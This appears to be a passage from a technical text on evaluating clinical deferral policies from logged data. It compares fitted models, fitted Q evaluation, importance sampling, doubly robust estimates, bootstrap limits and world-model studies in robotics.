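The model that ignores treatment gives the most precise estimate, but its estimate is the only wrong one. The model reproduces the average total in the log exactly, so checking its estimate against that average would not reveal the mistake. The doubly robust estimate corrects the mistake and is much less noisy than importance sampling, but it is less precise than the estimate from the correct fitted model.

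This works well because the episodes are short. If the machine has one fixed choice and the clinician chose something else, the ratio in the formula is zero, and the estimate from that visit on is the model's prediction $\hat V_t(s_t)$. In the 15-step example without deferral, about 10 of 10,000 patients still match the machine after 10 steps. The estimate remains unbiased only because a patient who matches for longer gets a very large correction, and most logs have no such patient. An error in the model's predictions for late steps will therefore usually remain in the doubly robust estimate, so agreement between the fitted-model and doubly robust estimates is weak evidence that those predictions are accurate.

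Deferral also helps here because the ratio is 1 at any step where the human from the log takes over, so every patient who has matched so far supplies a real outcome.

Jiang and Li require the patients used for the correction to be separate from those used to learn the policy and fit the predictions. The policy and the predictions may share data, so the third group in a three-way split can supply the corrections. Jiang and Li also describe a variant that removes some of the noise from random transitions, but it assumes the fitted transition probabilities are right, so it is a poor check on them.

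*Fitted Q evaluation* predicts totals directly, without first predicting the next state. It starts at the last step with $\hat V_{T+1}=0$. At each earlier step, the evaluator calculates for every logged record

$$y=r_t+\sum_{a'}\pi_g(a'\mid s_{t+1},t+1)\,\hat Q_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a')$$

and fits $\hat Q_t(s,a)$ to predict $y$ from the state and action. The sum uses the human's probabilities if the rule would defer in the next state, and the machine's otherwise.

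When states are discrete and fitted Q evaluation uses a separate average for each state, action and step, it is the same calculation as fitting a transition model step by step, because averaging $\hat V_{t+1}$ over the recorded next states gives its expectation under their observed proportions. The two estimates will therefore agree exactly, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

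For continuous states, the methods can give usefully different estimates. In the earlier example, a drug suppresses the virus in 80% of patients and fails in the rest, but a normal model put only 57% below the threshold. If the reward is 1 below the threshold and 0 otherwise, the normal model gives an estimate of 0.57, while fitted Q evaluation averages the recorded rewards and gets 0.80. Fitted Q evaluation assumes a form for the expected total reward instead of for the distribution of the next state, and that form can be wrong too.

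The methods have several errors in common:

| Can this bias the estimate? | Fitted model | Fitted Q evaluation | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form of the transition model | Yes | No, but the form of $\hat Q$ can be wrong | No | No, but the correction may be rare |
| Wrong logging probabilities | No | No | Yes | Only if the predictions are wrong too |
| Treatments missing from the log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
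| Unrecorded causes of both treatment and outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule learned from the same patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the fitted-model and importance-sampling estimates differ by more than their standard errors, at least one of them has a problem worth investigating. Agreement between them does not rule out the errors in the last three rows.

### Confidence limits from refitted models

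An evaluator may want a lower limit that the policy's true value is very likely to exceed. Hanna and colleagues compute one with the bootstrap described earlier, running rollouts of the evaluated policy in each refitted model. With 2,000 resamples, the evaluator sorts the 2,000 estimates and takes the 100th lowest, which should be higher than the true value for about 5% of logs.

Each refitted model also needs enough rollouts. In the HIV example, 100 rollouts per resample would widen the spread of values by about a fifth, and 1,000 would widen it by only 2%. For the gain from deferring, the evaluator should calculate both policies' values in each refitted model and sort the differences.

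Hanna and colleagues tested the method on their two simulated problems, the car on the hill and the point between cliffs. They took the true values from a million rollouts of the evaluated policy. For each log size, they then calculated lower limits from 400 separate logs for the car and 100 for the cliffs.

In the cliff problem, refitted models of the right form needed fewer episodes than importance sampling to give limits close to the true value. In the car problem, one version of importance sampling gave tighter limits when logs were small, because the model's default for untried actions made the model's estimates pessimistic. As the logs grew, the refitted models came to give the tighter limits. The limits from refitted models of the right form were too high in roughly 5% of logs or fewer, except when a log held only a couple of episodes.

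Resampling can't correct a model of the wrong form, as the earlier cliff example showed. The HIV model that ignores treatment would give a lower limit of about 2.59 on average, but the true value is 2.34. A limit meant to exceed the true value in 5% of logs would exceed it in nearly all of them, and a larger log would bring the limit closer to the wrong value of 2.66.

Hanna and colleagues therefore also resampled a weighted version of the doubly robust estimate, which they prefer when the quality of the model is unknown. Its confidence limit approaches the true value with enough data, even if the model is wrong. But with a wrong model of the cliff problem, it did worse than importance sampling until the log was fairly large.

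### What happened when researchers knew the true returns

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) tests how well off-policy evaluation works in medicine by simulating the treatment of eight invented diseases. The log came from a simulated clinical trial that assigned treatments at random, so nothing unrecorded influenced both treatment and outcome. The researchers trained policies on this log, estimated their average returns from 131,072 further episodes per disease, and compared the estimates with the average returns from running each policy in the simulator for 1,000 episodes.

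The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for two of the policies. One imitates the log and had a true average return of 18.5. The other, trained by conservative Q-learning, was the best of the learned policies, with a true average return of 78.0.

| Method | Error for the imitating policy | Error for the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.7 |
| The same, divided by the sum of weights | 2.3 | 10.7 |
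| Importance sampling, step by step | 2.3 | 56.0 |
| The same, divided by the sum of weights | 6.7 | 46.9 |
| Regression of returns | 12.3 | 106.4 |

Choosing treatments at random returned about 0 on average, and a policy that could see the hidden disease state returned 95.2. The regression's typical error for the best policy was larger than the gap between these two returns, although the test log had about four times as many episodes as SLTD's HIV data had patients. Hargrave and colleagues found reasonable accuracy only for the two policies whose actions were most like those in the log. The more a deferral policy defers to the clinicians who produced the log, the more closely its actions match the logged ones, so these methods should work best for policies that defer often.

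The study's regression predicts returns directly, so it provides no evidence about rollouts in a fitted transition model. But it does show that an evaluator can't assume these other estimates are correct whenever they disagree with the fitted model's.

The most recent comparisons of fitted dynamics with real results come from robotics. Researchers train *world models*, which predict the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions. They run a policy in the model, judge from the predicted video whether the task succeeded, and compare the success rate with the policy's success rate on a real robot or in a conventional simulator. These comparisons can include bad policies because a laboratory, unlike a clinic, can run them safely.

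*RoboScape* (2025) comes close to the test described at the start of this section. The researchers saved versions of one robot policy at different stages of training and ran each 100 times in the true simulator and in the world model. The success rates in the two had a correlation of 0.95, but two other world models had much lower correlations on the same task. In *PlayWorld* (2026), with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy, the correlation was 0.88. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation across four tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.89 after the researchers added supervision from the physical state to the model's training. So the quality of the estimate depends heavily on the model.

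Estimates can correlate perfectly with real success rates and still be wrong, for example if the model adds 20 percentage points to every rate. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model preserved the ranking of policies but had trouble predicting realistic contact with objects. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made the tasks easier than they were in reality, but the size of the error is uncertain because there were only five real trials per policy and task.

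*DreamTrue* (2026) reports enough data to estimate how such errors would affect a comparison between policies. Its baseline model often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. According to the line that best fits its results, the model would estimate a success rate of 9% for a policy that never succeeds and close to 100% for one that always does. If a machine alone succeeded 20% of the time and a combined policy 60%, the model's estimates would be 27% and 64%. The estimated gain from deferring would be 37 points instead of 40, because the model overestimates the weaker policy's success rate more.

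The improved model in the same paper overestimated the overall success rate by only 0.4 points, or one extra success in 240 trials. But its estimates for individual combinations of policy, task and difficulty were off by 7 points on average. These errors cancelled in the overall figure, though they would not in a comparison of two policies on one task.

If errors of that size are independent and roughly normal, the model would correctly rank two policies 30 points apart about 99% of the time, but two policies 3 points apart only about 59% of the time. A fitted model may therefore be good enough to tell a useful deferral rule from a bad machine, but not to choose between neighbouring values of the deferral cost.

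Rankings can also depend on computational settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies in five world models. When the researchers cut the number of steps for generating each prediction to two, some of the models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots, while others kept the right order. An evaluator who doesn't know the true ranking can still repeat the rollouts with different numerical settings and see whether the ranking changes.

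Some of the strongest results come from an easier test, in which the model receives the actions that the robots actually took, so the policy never has to react to the model's mistakes. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 on such a test, for six policies with 90 sessions each. *DreamTrue* also used recorded actions. In a deferral rollout, a wrong prediction can change the next treatment and even who chooses it. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient has recovered, the rule may keep the machine in charge, and everything after that visit follows from the wrong decision.

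Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, ran the harder version, in which the policy chooses each action from the model's predictions. They chained 324,000 short simulated segments into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each, and human annotators compared the outcomes with real ones. How well a model could evaluate policies depended mainly on whether it kept following the robot's actions over long rollouts, and much less on how realistic its short rollouts looked. For patient records, the equivalent check is to simulate several visits ahead from real starting points and compare the results with held-out patients who received the same treatments, because a model that predicts the next visit well can still be inaccurate by the tenth.
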